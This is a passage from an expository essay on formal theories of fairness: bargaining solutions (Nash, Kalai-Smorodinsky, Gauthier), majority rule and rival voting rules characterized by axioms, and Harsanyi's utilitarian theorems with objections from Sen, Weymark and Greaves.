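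Both solutions give Dan less than half of the money because he needs only 25 pounds to reach half of his maximum utility, whereas Clara needs 50. If we start from an equal split and move one pound from Dan to Clara, her utility rises by 2 per cent and his falls by about 1 per cent, so the product of the two increases. Further transfers increase the product until Clara has 66.67 pounds. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives Dan less than Clara because he needs less money than she does to reach any given fraction of his maximum utility.

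Since these utilities come from preferences over lotteries, the square root describes Dan's attitude to risk. He would accept 25 pounds instead of an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing, while Clara would want 50. Someone as cautious as Dan may accept a poor offer rather than risk the talks collapsing, so it could be reasonable to forecast that he will get a third of the money. Nash asked what two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect.

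However, the evidence for such forecasts is weak. *On welfarism and scale invariance* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the bargaining problem and what each side knew about the other. Moving the zero points of the utility scales generally left agreements unchanged. Changing the units affected agreements, except when the relevant information was private. Assuming that the participants were selfish, Navarro and Veszteg conclude that there is little support for solutions based on abstract units of utility.

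The result is even harder to defend as a fair division. Dan may be cautious because he is behind with his rent and will lose his room unless he finds 30 pounds today, or he may be wealthy and dislike gambling. Most people would want to know which before dividing the money, and many would give Dan more than half if he was about to lose his room. But if his utilities are the same either way, no rule in Nash's framework can treat the two cases differently.

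Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, quotes the economist Ken Binmore's complaint that people misunderstand Nash when they read his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti agrees about the axioms but still thinks Nash's solution is fair. He uses a weak test of impartiality, under which an arbitrator should not choose an outcome if another would improve both the better-off and the worse-off positions, even if different people would occupy them.

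Suppose we could compare Clara's and Dan's utilities, and found that on the shared scale Dan's utility is 10.75 times the square root of his money. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would then give Clara 61.8 units and Dan 66.4, while Nash's would give Clara 66.7 and Dan 62.1. Nash's solution gives more to both the better-off person (66.7 rather than 66.4) and the worse-off person (62.1 rather than 61.8). Mariotti proves that Nash's is the only scale-invariant solution that always passes the test, whatever the true scales are.

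This is a good reason for an arbitrator who cannot compare utilities to prefer Nash's solution to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. But a division can pass the test and still be very unequal. If Dan's utility on the shared scale is the square root of his money, Nash's solution passes even though it gives Clara 66.7 units of utility and Dan 5.8.

### Bargaining as a basis for morality

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to derive morality from a bargain. He presents justice as a rational disposition to cooperate and looks for its content in the agreement that ideally rational people would reach. These bargainers begin from an initial position, claim as much as they rationally can, and then make concessions. His principle of minimax relative concession requires the largest proportional concession to be as small as possible.

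For Clara and Dan, this gives the same division as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, with each conceding 38.2 per cent of their claim. Under Nash's solution, Clara would concede 33.3 per cent and Dan 42.3 per cent. If Gauthier's argument worked, it would be an ambitious example of the grounding view, because even a purely self-interested person would have a reason to accept a principle of justice.

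Brian Barry objected to the starting point. Suppose another offer guarantees Clara 40 pounds if the talks fail, while Dan would still get nothing. Nash's solution then raises her share of the 100 pounds from 66.67 to 80, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's raises it from 61.80 to 77.08. The person with the better fallback gets more, and the model contains no information about how she got that fallback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection this way: a starting point that reflects people's relative strength in a state of nature leaves very little room for redistribution. Barry called such theories "justice as mutual advantage", and they fail even a minimal standard of impartiality or equality.

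Gauthier excluded from the starting point any advantages that people had gained by making others worse off. The bargaining axioms do not justify this restriction, so it needs a separate defence. It also does little for someone who has never had much to offer.

Another objection applies even if everybody starts from the same position. The economist John Roemer argued in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986) that utility levels alone contain too little information for a theory of justice. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a prize that only one of two people can win. In one case the prize is a dollar for either of them, and in the other it is a dollar for one and ten dollars for the other. Both solutions recommend a fifty-fifty lottery in each case.

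Suppose we can give Clara a concert ticket or Dan a medicine he needs, but not both. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, we can set the ticket at 1 for Clara, the medicine at 1 for Dan, and getting nothing at 0 for each. The problem is then symmetric, so both solutions recommend tossing a coin.

This result is due partly to welfarism and partly to scale invariance, which rules out comparing people's utilities. A welfarist who could compare them would give Dan the medicine, because he would gain more from it. But even a complete and comparable record of utilities would leave out rights and claims. Suppose Dan earned the 100 pounds, and Clara is only looking after it for him. We could not learn from their utilities that the money is his. A bargaining theorist could represent his right by assuming that Dan keeps the whole sum if the talks fail, but then that assumption settles the division,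 leaving nothing for the axioms to determine.

### Describing goods, needs and claims

We do not have to describe a division by utilities alone. In the theory of fair allocation, economists describe the goods themselves and people's preferences over them. They call an allocation envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share. To apply this test to Clara and Dan, we need to know that they are dividing money, but we do not need utility numbers. Whoever received less than 50 pounds would prefer the other's share, so an equal split is the only envy-free way to divide the full amount, however cautious Dan is.

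The test is less straightforward when people produce what they share. The Stanford entry reports that if people have unequal skills, and some of the highly skilled strongly dislike work, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. This is because the absence of envy combines two ideals: people with the same preferences should do equally well whatever their skills, and people with the same skills should not envy each other whatever their preferences. A model containing only utilities could not represent this conflict because it would not include anyone's skills.

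Theorists have also added needs and claims. The Stanford entry lists models of compensation for different needs and of rationing according to claims. Chun and Thomson added claims to Nash's framework in a 1992 paper included in the collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*. In his interview with Chun and Chambers, Thomson discusses how studying conflicting claims can serve as an introduction to economic design.

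Suppose a bankrupt firm has 100 pounds left and owes Clara 90 pounds and Dan 60. If they share the money in proportion to their claims, Clara gets 60 pounds and Dan gets 40. If they receive equal amounts, each gets 50. If they bear equal losses, Clara gets 65 and Dan gets 35. All three rules use the same information, so adding claims to the model allows claims to affect the division but doesn't determine how.

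Adding information to the model also weakens the theorems. *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) restates Nash's axioms for a model that includes the alternatives themselves as well as utilities, and proves that the restated axioms hardly restrict the outcome. We can choose an efficient outcome for each of any finite number of bargaining problems, and provided that our choices do not directly contradict an axiom, some rule satisfies all the axioms and gives exactly those outcomes. Nash's axioms therefore single out one solution only if we also assume that nothing but utility matters.

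de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, does not think we should take that assumption for granted, because it is hard to tell what it implies about actual divisions. He describes five problems that have the same graph in Nash's framework. In one, two people divide four dollars and care only about the expected amount. In another they divide four apples and four bananas, and one person cares only about the total number of fruit while the other wants a balance of both. Nash's framework requires the same pair of utilities in every case.

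To recover Nash's solution in a richer model, de Clippel adds the seemingly harmless axiom that the bargainers' preferences over unavailable options make no difference. As he points out, this makes their attitudes to risk irrelevant when the only possibilities are a fixed benefit for one person, a fixed benefit for the other, or nothing. Combined with his other axioms, it leads back to the coin toss between the ticket and the medicine. His version still improves on Nash's, because anyone who dislikes the coin toss now has a specific axiom to dispute.

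Even a model that includes goods may leave out what the goods are. In his 1986 article Roemer also considered a model with quantities of goods, and derived equality of welfare from axioms that he offered as an account of equality of resources. To support one axiom, he gave an example in which Bob gets less utility than Andrea because of his endorphin levels. Someone who wants to equalize resources might agree to count endorphins as a hidden resource. But Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, objected that the axiom covers far more than such cases. The goods in the model have quantities but no names, so the axiom also applies to goods that have nothing to do with hidden resources. The most natural reason to accept it so generally is that only utility matters, which a supporter of equal resources denies.

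Roemer concluded that a theory of justice must take account of which goods people are dividing, and Scanlon agrees. Scanlon adds that any list of resources needs a defence that appeals to people's needs and interests. In his example, people of different faiths share an interest in being able to follow their convictions, so protection against discrimination belongs on the list. But he finds it odd to compensate believers for guilt their religion causes, even if the guilt lowers their utility, since they do not regard their convictions as bad luck.

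Richer models can include needs, rights and claims, so formal methods don't have to leave them out, but the theorist still has to decide which ones to include. Suppose we divide 100 pounds between Dan and Clara, and Dan has to spend 20 pounds on medicine. We give Dan 60 pounds and Clara 40, so that each has 40 left after Dan buys the medicine. A model with an entry for needs can represent this division. It could just as easily represent a 20-pound taste for champagne, so the theorist has to decide whether that taste is a need before proving anything.

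## What deriving a rule from axioms proves

Once a theorist has settled on a model and a list of axioms, the rest is deduction. For example, in 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May published a proof that majority rule is the only rule for votes between two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and a third axiom, positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness requires that if an option is winning or tied, and one voter switches to it while everyone else votes as before, it must then be the sole winner.

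### Why only majority rule is left

Suppose three members of a five-member village council vote to build a bridge and two vote to build a playground, but the council's rule gives the playground a win or a tie. This rule must break one of May's axioms.

Suppose all five members change their votes, so that the playground has three votes and the bridge has two. By neutrality, the bridge must win or tie. Next, one of the playground's three supporters switches to the bridge. By positive responsiveness, the bridge must then be the sole winner. But it has three votes to the playground's two, just as it did at the start, and by anonymity it doesn't matter which three members support it. So the bridge should have been the sole winner at the start.

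The same argument works for any majority, except that a bigger lead takes more switches. If a council of six splits three to three, reversing every vote produces another three-three split. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same, and neutrality requires it to be reversed, so it can only be a tie.

The proof needs all three axioms, because other rules satisfy any two of them. If one member's vote decides everything, the rule satisfies neutrality and positive responsiveness. If the council builds the playground unless at least four members want the bridge, the rule satisfies anonymity and positive responsiveness. If the council declares a tie unless at least four members agree, the rule satisfies anonymity and neutrality.

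### A new reason or a restatement

Suppose a council member already supports majority rule because she thinks the larger side should get its way. If she accepts positive responsiveness only because majority rule satisfies it, the theorem gives her no new reason to support the rule. But she may also think that no member has more authority than another, that neither project deserves a head start, and that every vote should be able to break a tie. If she would believe these things even if she had never thought about majorities, she has learned from the theorem that they support majority rule.

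This argument for majority rule depends on positive responsiveness as well as equality. If we keep anonymity and neutrality but weaken positive responsiveness to the requirement that extra votes never hurt an option, four rules are possible for the council of five: an option needs three votes to win, or four, or five, or the result is always a tie. Someone who thinks a council should not act on a one-vote margin can therefore reject positive responsiveness, and with it majority rule, while still treating everyone equally.

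Democratic theorists disagree about how close the connection is. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), included May's theorem among four possible justifications for majority rule. The philosopher Ben Saunders argued in 2010 that political equality does not require majority rule. He described a lottery in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. With three votes out of five, the bridge would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. The lottery treats voters alike and options alike, and each extra vote improves an option's chances. May's theorem doesn't cover it, because May assumes that the same ballots always produce the same result. The theorem can therefore support majority rule only for people who already want ballots rather than chance to determine the outcome.

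### Rival rules have their own theorems

When there are three or more options, several rules can extend majority rule, and theorists have characterized many of them. In 1974 the mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that a lone voter's favourite wins. Cancellation requires all options to tie if, for every pair of them, as many voters prefer the first to the second as the reverse.

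Four years later, Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, a version of reinforcement for rankings, and a Condorcet condition. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences. The Condorcet condition requires, roughly, that if a majority prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must not place the second directly above the first.

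The two rules can disagree. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, discusses a 19-voter election that Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin devised.

| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

The Borda count elects B, with 22 points to A's 20 and C's 15. Kemeny's rule puts A first. The ranking A, B, C contradicts eight voters about A and B, five about B and C, and ten about A and C. That makes 23 contradictions, and every other ranking has at least 25.

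A supporter of the Borda count can point out that 15 of these voters cancel out, because five rank A over B over C, five rank B over C over A, and five rank C over A over B. Three of the other four voters put B first. A supporter of Kemeny's rule can reply that the Borda count ranks B directly above A even though 11 of the 19 voters prefer A to B.

Both sides can also claim to respect reinforcement. If we look only at winners, the 15 voters produce a three-way tie and the other four elect B, so reinforcement requires B to win. If we look at whole rankings, it requires nothing here, because Kemeny's rule gives the 15 voters a tie between three rankings, none of which is B, A, C, the ranking it gives the other four.

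Even the plurality rule, which elects the option that the most voters rank first, can be characterized by axioms. Terzopoulou (2023) presents a theorem by the economist Stephen Ching that plurality is the only rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and independence of dominated alternatives. Under the last axiom, if every voter ranks one option above another, removing the lower one should not change the winners.

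The main idea of the proof is to divide the voters into groups in which no two people have the same favourite. The axioms imply that within each group, all the favourites tie. Suppose three voters put A first and two put B first. We can divide them into two groups that each have one supporter of A and one of B, and a third group with the remaining supporter of A. A and B tie in the first two groups and A wins the third, so by reinforcement A wins overall.

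The Borda count violates this axiom, since C's withdrawal changed the winner of the five-voter election even though everyone ranked C below B. So supporters of plurality can cite an axiom against the Borda count, just as supporters of the Borda count can cite one against Kemeny's rule. All these theorems are correct, so a characterization alone cannot settle which rule to use.

Axioms are also not the only way to single out a rule. Endriss (2017), in *Computational Social Choice*, lists two others. One is to treat the ballots as distorted copies of an objectively correct ranking and find the winner most likely to be correct. The other is to start from elections with a clear consensus and find the one that the actual ballots most resemble.

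### Axioms made to fit a rule

A theorist who likes a rule can characterize it by listing its properties until no other rule has them all. If the numbers of voters and options are fixed, this always works, because we can describe any rule completely by listing its result for every profile. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that even propositional logic, one of the simplest formal languages, can express every possible property of a voting rule in this setting. The fact that a rule can be characterized is therefore no evidence that it is good. This is one reason to start, as Thomson advises, from properties that matter rather than from a favourite rule.

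But an axiom can be good even if someone found it by working backwards from the rule. Faithfulness is reasonable whether or not Young was looking for a way to derive the Borda count. An axiom's merit depends on whether we can give a reason for it without mentioning the rule.

This is harder to do for cancellation. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over B over A. Every pair of options is evenly matched, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Someone who thinks first choices matter most would say that A and C should tie and that B, which nobody ranks first, should lose. To defend cancellation, we would have to argue that only pairwise comparisons count, which is already much of what separates the Borda count from plurality.

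In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) observe that our confidence in an axiom depends partly on what we think its author was trying to do. Their example is the independence axiom for gambles: if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Suppose an author assumed this only for gambles whose prizes are prime numbers. The restricted axiom is logically weaker, so anyone who accepts the original must accept it too. Yet readers would probably trust it less, because they would wonder what problem the author had found with other numbers.

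They contrast this with a version that leaves out gambles involving probabilities below 0.1. The rationale for that restriction is that experiments have found that people have trouble understanding small probabilities. It is reasonable to suspect an author's motives when we have nothing else to go on, but we should drop the suspicion once the author provides a good reason.

### How a proof constrains belief

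A more general objection is that any argument of this kind is circular. In a characterization, the axioms together are equivalent to the rule, so anyone who doubts the rule can doubt the axioms to the same degree. The proof would be useless if our beliefs were already perfectly consistent, but they often aren't, and we can measure the inconsistency.

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in each of four axioms, in the sense that she thinks the right rule must satisfy it. She then learns that the four together imply some consequence. She gives each axiom a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 40 per cent, and she should be at least 60 per cent confident in the consequence. If her doubts are independent, the minimum rises to about 66 per cent. If they all come from a single objection that would defeat all four axioms, it rises to 90 per cent.

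But suppose she gives the consequence only a 10 per cent chance of being true. The axioms can't all be right unless the consequence is, so there must be at least a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. Her doubts about the four axioms must then add up to at least 90 percentage points, but they now add up to only 40.

In general, a person's doubts about the axioms plus her confidence in the consequence must come to at least 100 points. This person's come to 50, so she has to find another 50 somewhere. She could do it in any of these ways:

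- raise her confidence in the consequence from 10 to 60 per cent
- lower her confidence in every axiom from 90 to 77.5 per cent
- lower her confidence in one axiom from 90 to 40 per cent and leave the others alone

If someone accepts the axioms but rejects the rule, the proof shows that she has to change one of her beliefs. Which one she should change depends on her reasons for each. Suppose she rejects majority rule for constitutional amendments because she thinks the existing constitution should have an advantage. May's theorem will show her that she is objecting to neutrality, the axiom that requires a rule to treat both options alike, and she may decide that she never accepted it for amendments.

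Characterizations of rival rules further limit how confident someone can consistently be in the axioms. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each of Young's four axioms should be at least 60 per cent confident that the Borda count is the right rule. If she is equally confident in each of the three axioms for Kemeny's rule, she should be at least 70 per cent confident that Kemeny's rule is right. The two can't both be the right rule for the same election, so her confidence in them should total no more than 100 per cent, but it totals at least 130. She might not notice this inconsistency if she considered only one of the theorems.

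All these calculations treat axioms as strict requirements. Some people instead see them as good features that might be worth giving up for others. They could be certain that all four of Young's axioms describe good features and still reject the Borda count.

### What an equivalence is good for

Gilboa and colleagues are mainly interested in economists who want to predict behaviour. An equivalence theorem seems to offer these economists very little. If 78 per cent of the people in a data set choose as though they were maximizing utility, then the same 78 per cent satisfy the equivalent axioms, so restating the theory as axioms does not make it fit the data any better.

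Gilboa and colleagues think the case for axioms is much clearer when the aim is to recommend something. Many people would find it strange to be told to maximize a function, especially where emotions are involved. They are more likely to agree that they should be able to compare any two options, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. A theorem shows that, for a finite set of options, meeting these two conditions is equivalent to maximizing a function. Gilboa and colleagues call such theorems rhetorical devices, meaning reasoning that truly convinces people and that those people might use themselves in the next debate. They say the same of axioms in social choice.

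Arguments from axioms have changed people's minds. Around 1950, several leading economists, including Paul Samuelson and Jacob Marschak, saw no reason to give expected utility a special status in the theory of risk. Gilboa and colleagues, drawing on the historian Ivan Moscati, report that arguments from the axioms persuaded these economists to treat it as the benchmark, and that letters from the statistician Leonard Savage were especially important.

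However, an argument can be persuasive without being good. Gilboa and colleagues themselves compare axiomatizations to framing effects, in which the same thing seems more or less reasonable depending on how it is presented. If people like the axioms but dislike the equivalent rule, one of these reactions must be mistaken, and it could be the first. Gilboa and colleagues also suggest a test of rationality, by which a way of behaving is rational for a person if that person would not want to change it after seeing it analysed. Applying this test to a characterization means examining the rule and its results in particular cases as well as the axioms.

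Looking at a formula's consequences was decisive in one case from the history of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. An early formula multiplied the value of each prize by a weight that depended on its probability. Suppose an even chance gets a weight of 0.6, certainty gets a weight of 1, and money counts at face value. A gamble with equal chances of paying 100 or 99 pounds then scores 119.4, while a certain 100 pounds scores only 100. Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that every formula of this type has such results unless the weights are proportional to the probabilities, which gave people a reason to doubt the formula they had started from. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who created prospect theory, later adopted a different formula that avoids the problem.

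### Measuring strength and surprise

A characterization seems more impressive when it derives a precise result from weak axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein try to measure this by defining an axiom's strength as the proportion of all possible rules it excludes. Of the 81 rules for two voters and two options, anonymity excludes 54, neutrality 72 and positive responsiveness 68, so their strengths are about 0.67, 0.89 and 0.84.

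One measure of how surprising a theorem is divides the combined strength of its axioms by the sum of their separate strengths. May's three axioms together exclude 80 rules, and the numbers they exclude separately add up to 194, so his theorem scores 0.41. The highest possible score is 1, which occurs when no two axioms exclude the same rule. The impossibility theorem that replaces positive responsiveness with a ban on ties scores 0.42.

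We learn little about justification from either measure. Strength depends on how many rules an axiom excludes, and most of the excluded rules are ones nobody would propose. Endriss and Schmidtlein calculate that for an odd number of voters, Condorcet consistency is stronger than neutrality when there are three options but weaker when there are four. Adding a fourth option hardly affects the case for either axiom.

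The measure of surprise also fails to detect circular arguments. With three voters and two options there are 6,561 possible rules, of which 81 satisfy anonymity, 81 satisfy neutrality and 69 satisfy positive responsiveness. May's theorem then scores 0.337. If we replace positive responsiveness with the axiom "the option with more votes wins", the score only falls to 0.336, even though the derivation is now worthless because, for three voters, that axiom is majority rule. When every axiom excludes nearly all the rules, any theorem with three axioms will score about a third. Endriss and Schmidtlein acknowledge that in elections of a realistic size, an axiom's strength, meaning the share of rules it excludes, is very close to 1.

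### When voters are strategic

Lehtinen thinks it is a mistake to judge voting rules by axioms at all. The axioms are supposed to connect results to people's preferences, but a voting rule uses only their ballots, and people may misreport their preferences to get a better result. He argues that this strategic voting can make any voting rule violate any condition that distinguishes the common rules from one another.

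He illustrates this with the 19-voter election. Saari has proposed that removing voters who cancel out in a cycle, like the 15 described earlier, should not change the result. If everyone votes sincerely, the Borda count meets this requirement. Kemeny's rule does not, because it elects A with all 19 voters but B with only the remaining four.

Now suppose people vote strategically. Under Kemeny's rule, the three voters who rank B over A over C can pretend A is their last choice. B then wins with all 19 voters, as Saari requires. Under the Borda count, three of the five voters who rank C over A over B can give up on C and pretend A is their first choice. A then beats B by 23 points to 22, so the Borda count no longer gives the result Saari requires.

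Lehtinen would compare voting rules by how often they elect the candidate with the greatest total utility. In his models, that candidate usually wins more often when people vote strategically, because strategic voting lets them express how strongly they feel.

His objection does not affect May's theorem. He accepts that strategic voting cannot violate anonymity or neutrality. When there are only two options, nobody can gain under majority rule by voting for the one they like less. He also concedes that he has no general proof of his claim about other conditions. Even if every rule can violate them, some rules may do so much less often than others. He replies that nobody has studied this with a plausible model of strategic voting, but that is a reason to do the research rather than ignore the conditions.

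Axioms can also be valuable as guarantees about ballots. Lehtinen discusses an example by Nicolaus Tideman in which 11 people vote in a runoff, where the two options ranked first by the most voters go to a second round.

| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A drops out and B beats C by seven votes to four. Suppose the last voter comes to prefer B to C and puts B first. A and C now tie for last place, and if the tie-break eliminates C, A beats B by six votes to five, so B loses because a voter ranked it higher. Lehtinen says that this voter would see the danger and keep C at the top of her ballot. She might, but she would have to know how the others were voting and hide her support for B to help it. She would need to do neither under a rule that satisfies monotonicity, the condition that moving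 a winner up a ballot never makes it lose.

Lehtinen replaces the axioms with a standard that also needs defending. He takes it to be obviously true that the best candidate is the one with the greatest total utility, but people who care about rights or about the worst off would disagree.

### When the options are the problem

In a blog post, *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects instead that theorists try to rank options morally without mentioning what the options are. He imagines a group that can murder everyone outside the group, murder only the outsiders who are over six feet tall, or murder nobody. Even if everyone in the group prefers the first option, the group should obviously murder nobody. He concludes that one of Arrow's conditions, which requires every collective ranking to be achievable by some set of individual rankings, is obviously wrong.

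Caplan's example also works against May's theorem. Under neutrality, a rule can't treat options differently because of what they are, so if the council of five votes three to two for murder instead of a playground, the axioms require murder to win. The victims' lack of a vote matters, because anonymity requires equal treatment of voters but does not determine who should have a vote. But giving the victims a vote would not always save them, because they might be outnumbered.

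Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok suggested that social choice theory is about choosing between morally acceptable options. We would first remove the murders from the list, then vote on the rest. Caplan accepts that this would be coherent, but he thinks it may leave few options and would reduce social choice theorists from "moral architects to moral interior decorators".

Tabarrok's reply is good, and it leaves more for the theorists to do than Caplan suggests. In ordinary political decisions, such as choosing between a bridge and a playground or between two qualified candidates, deciding fairly is often more important than getting any particular result. A member who voted for the playground can think the council made a mistake and still believe that it was right to follow the majority, which would be much harder to say about murder.

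People also disagree about which options are acceptable. Some council members may consider a night-time curfew for teenagers reasonable, while others think it violates rights and should never come to a vote. If the council votes on whether to allow the proposal, it needs a voting rule for that decision too, and neutrality is then part of the dispute.

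## Reading a theorem as a moral conclusion

May's theorem leads to the familiar rule of majority voting, but other theorems lead to a formula, and someone then has to decide which moral claim it expresses. A much-debated example is the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017) that the classical utilitarians said very little in defence of totals. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but he did not explain why they should do this rather than, say, give extra weight to the badly off. Harsanyi claimed in the 1950s that two theorems supplied the missing argument. Their axioms concern rational choice and unanimous agreement and do not mention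 totals, so if he was right, the theorems would be a striking success for the grounding view.

### A scale made from gambles

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains both theorems with examples about fruit. Suppose Ella likes bananas best and coconuts least. We can give a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. If she finds an apple exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a banana and a 60 per cent chance of a coconut, the apple's utility is 0.4. If she finds a strawberry exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, the strawberry's utility is 0.6.

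The utility of any gamble is then the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a coin toss will give Ella either an apple or a strawberry. She can replace each fruit with the gamble she finds equally good, giving her a 40 per cent chance of a banana on heads and a 60 per cent chance on tails. Her overall chance of a banana is 50 per cent, so the toss has a utility of 0.5.

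This works only if Ella's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must be transitive. They must also satisfy the independence axiom for gambles, which allows her to make the replacements. Finally, whenever she ranks one prize between two others, she must find some gamble on those two equally good.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in Nash's theory, but the relative spacing is not. On any such scale, the apple is two fifths of the way from the coconut to the banana. This spacing describes the gambles Ella would accept, but it does not show that an apple gives her two fifths of the extra well-being over a coconut that a banana would.

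### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It has three conditions.

- Each person's preferences over prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.)
- The moral or social ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
- The Pareto principle holds for prospects. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

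The theorem concludes that the social utility of any prospect is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose that Finn also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and that a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for him. We want to know how good it is to give Ella an apple and Finn a strawberry. On the social scale, let two bananas count as 1 and two coconuts as 0, and consider two coin tosses.

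| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ella gets an apple, Finn gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ella gets an apple, Finn gets a coconut | Ella gets a coconut, Finn gets a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ella has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Finn has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good. Since social utility also averages over probabilities, the value of the apple and strawberry together must equal the value of the apple with a coconut plus the value of the strawberry with a coconut.

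We can value these two outcomes separately. Ella finds an apple as good as a 40 per cent chance of a banana, and Finn gets a coconut either way, so by the Pareto principle again, giving her the apple is worth 0.4 times as much as giving her a banana. Likewise, if Ella gets a coconut either way, giving Finn the strawberry is worth 0.7 times as much as giving him a banana. If a banana for Ella alone and a banana for Finn alone are each worth 0.5, the original allocation is worth 0.2 plus 0.35, or 0.55.

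The three conditions don't require those two weights to be equal. Weights of 0.9 for Ella and 0.1 for Finn would also satisfy them, although no classical utilitarian would accept such weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal treatment by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle is a moral premise, and it makes sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's.

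Sen also objected that the weights might depend on people's preferences, since the theorem establishes weights for only one set of utilities at a time. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered by proving a version in which the same weights apply whatever people's utilities are. He added a condition that the social ranking of two prospects depends only on people's utilities for those two. His version still allows unequal weights.

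### The impartial observer

In Harsanyi's other theorem, the impartial observer theorem of 1953, an observer has to rank prospects for a society without knowing which member she will be. She has an equal chance of being each person, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

The argument has three premises: the observer satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory; if she knew she would be Ella, she would rank prospects as Ella does; and the correct moral ranking is the one the observer would choose. They imply that the moral ranking depends on the average of the members' utilities, which gives the same ranking as their sum when the population is fixed.

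Rawls later used a similar device but argued that people choosing in ignorance would try to make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi instead assumed they would treat their ignorance as an ordinary gamble. Anyone who agrees with Rawls can therefore reject the first premise without being less impartial.

Harsanyi thought the aggregation theorem revealed less about the nature of morality than the observer theorem did. In a passage Mongin quotes, Harsanyi says the aggregation theorem's advantage is that it rests on "much weaker - almost trivial - philosophical assumptions". But both theorems end with a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so both need an argument that these utilities measure well-being.

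### When utility is not well-being

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not provided such an argument. Suppose we could measure well-being in some other way, and found that everyone's utility was the square root of their well-being. More well-being would still mean more utility, but total utility and total well-being could rank outcomes differently.

| Outcome for two people | Well-being | Total well-being | Utilities | Total utility |
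|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1 and 9 | 10 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Nearly equal | 4 and 5 | 9 | 2 and 2.24 | 4.24 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome, while Harsanyi's formula with equal weights favours the nearly equal one. In this case, the formula expresses prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Raising someone's well-being from 1 to 4 adds one unit of utility, while raising it from 5 to 9 adds only 0.76.

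As with Dan in the bargaining example, the square root describes an attitude to risk, but here the risk is to well-being, not money. Having 4 units for certain is as good as an even chance of 1 or 9, even though the gamble averages 5. The theorem therefore turns people's caution about their own lives into a social preference for equality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this link matters even if the theorem does not establish utilitarianism.

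Sen concluded that the aggregation theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such — only linearity". In 1991 the economist John Weymark made a further point, which *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) distinguishes from Sen's. Expected utility theory is about how people rank prospects. If we squared all of Ella's utilities, her prospects would stay in the same order. If we squared everyone's utilities, we would have to write the social formula as a sum of square roots. Weymark thought the choice between these sets of numbers was arbitrary, so it could not matter morally whether the formula was a plain sum.

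Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing a "camouflage operation". He said that if we always choose the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, we are utilitarians, and refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises this. Greaves does not think this answers Sen, and the example in the table supports her. If the well-being numbers are meaningful, Harsanyi and a classical utilitarian would choose different outcomes, so they disagree about more than terminology.

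The gap between Harsanyi's formula and its moral reading illustrates Mongin's point, in his 2003 essay, that people have to attach the moral ideas to the formal conditions. Harsanyi's proof treats utility as a function with certain properties, and it would be equally valid if utility measured only willingness to gamble. In his 1994 article, Mongin wrote that the theorem achieves something significant, but that "its ethical message is not easily summarised".

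### Whether well-being has a scale of its own

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether the well-being numbers in such examples mean anything definite. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. We can all tell which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage does not settle whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume.

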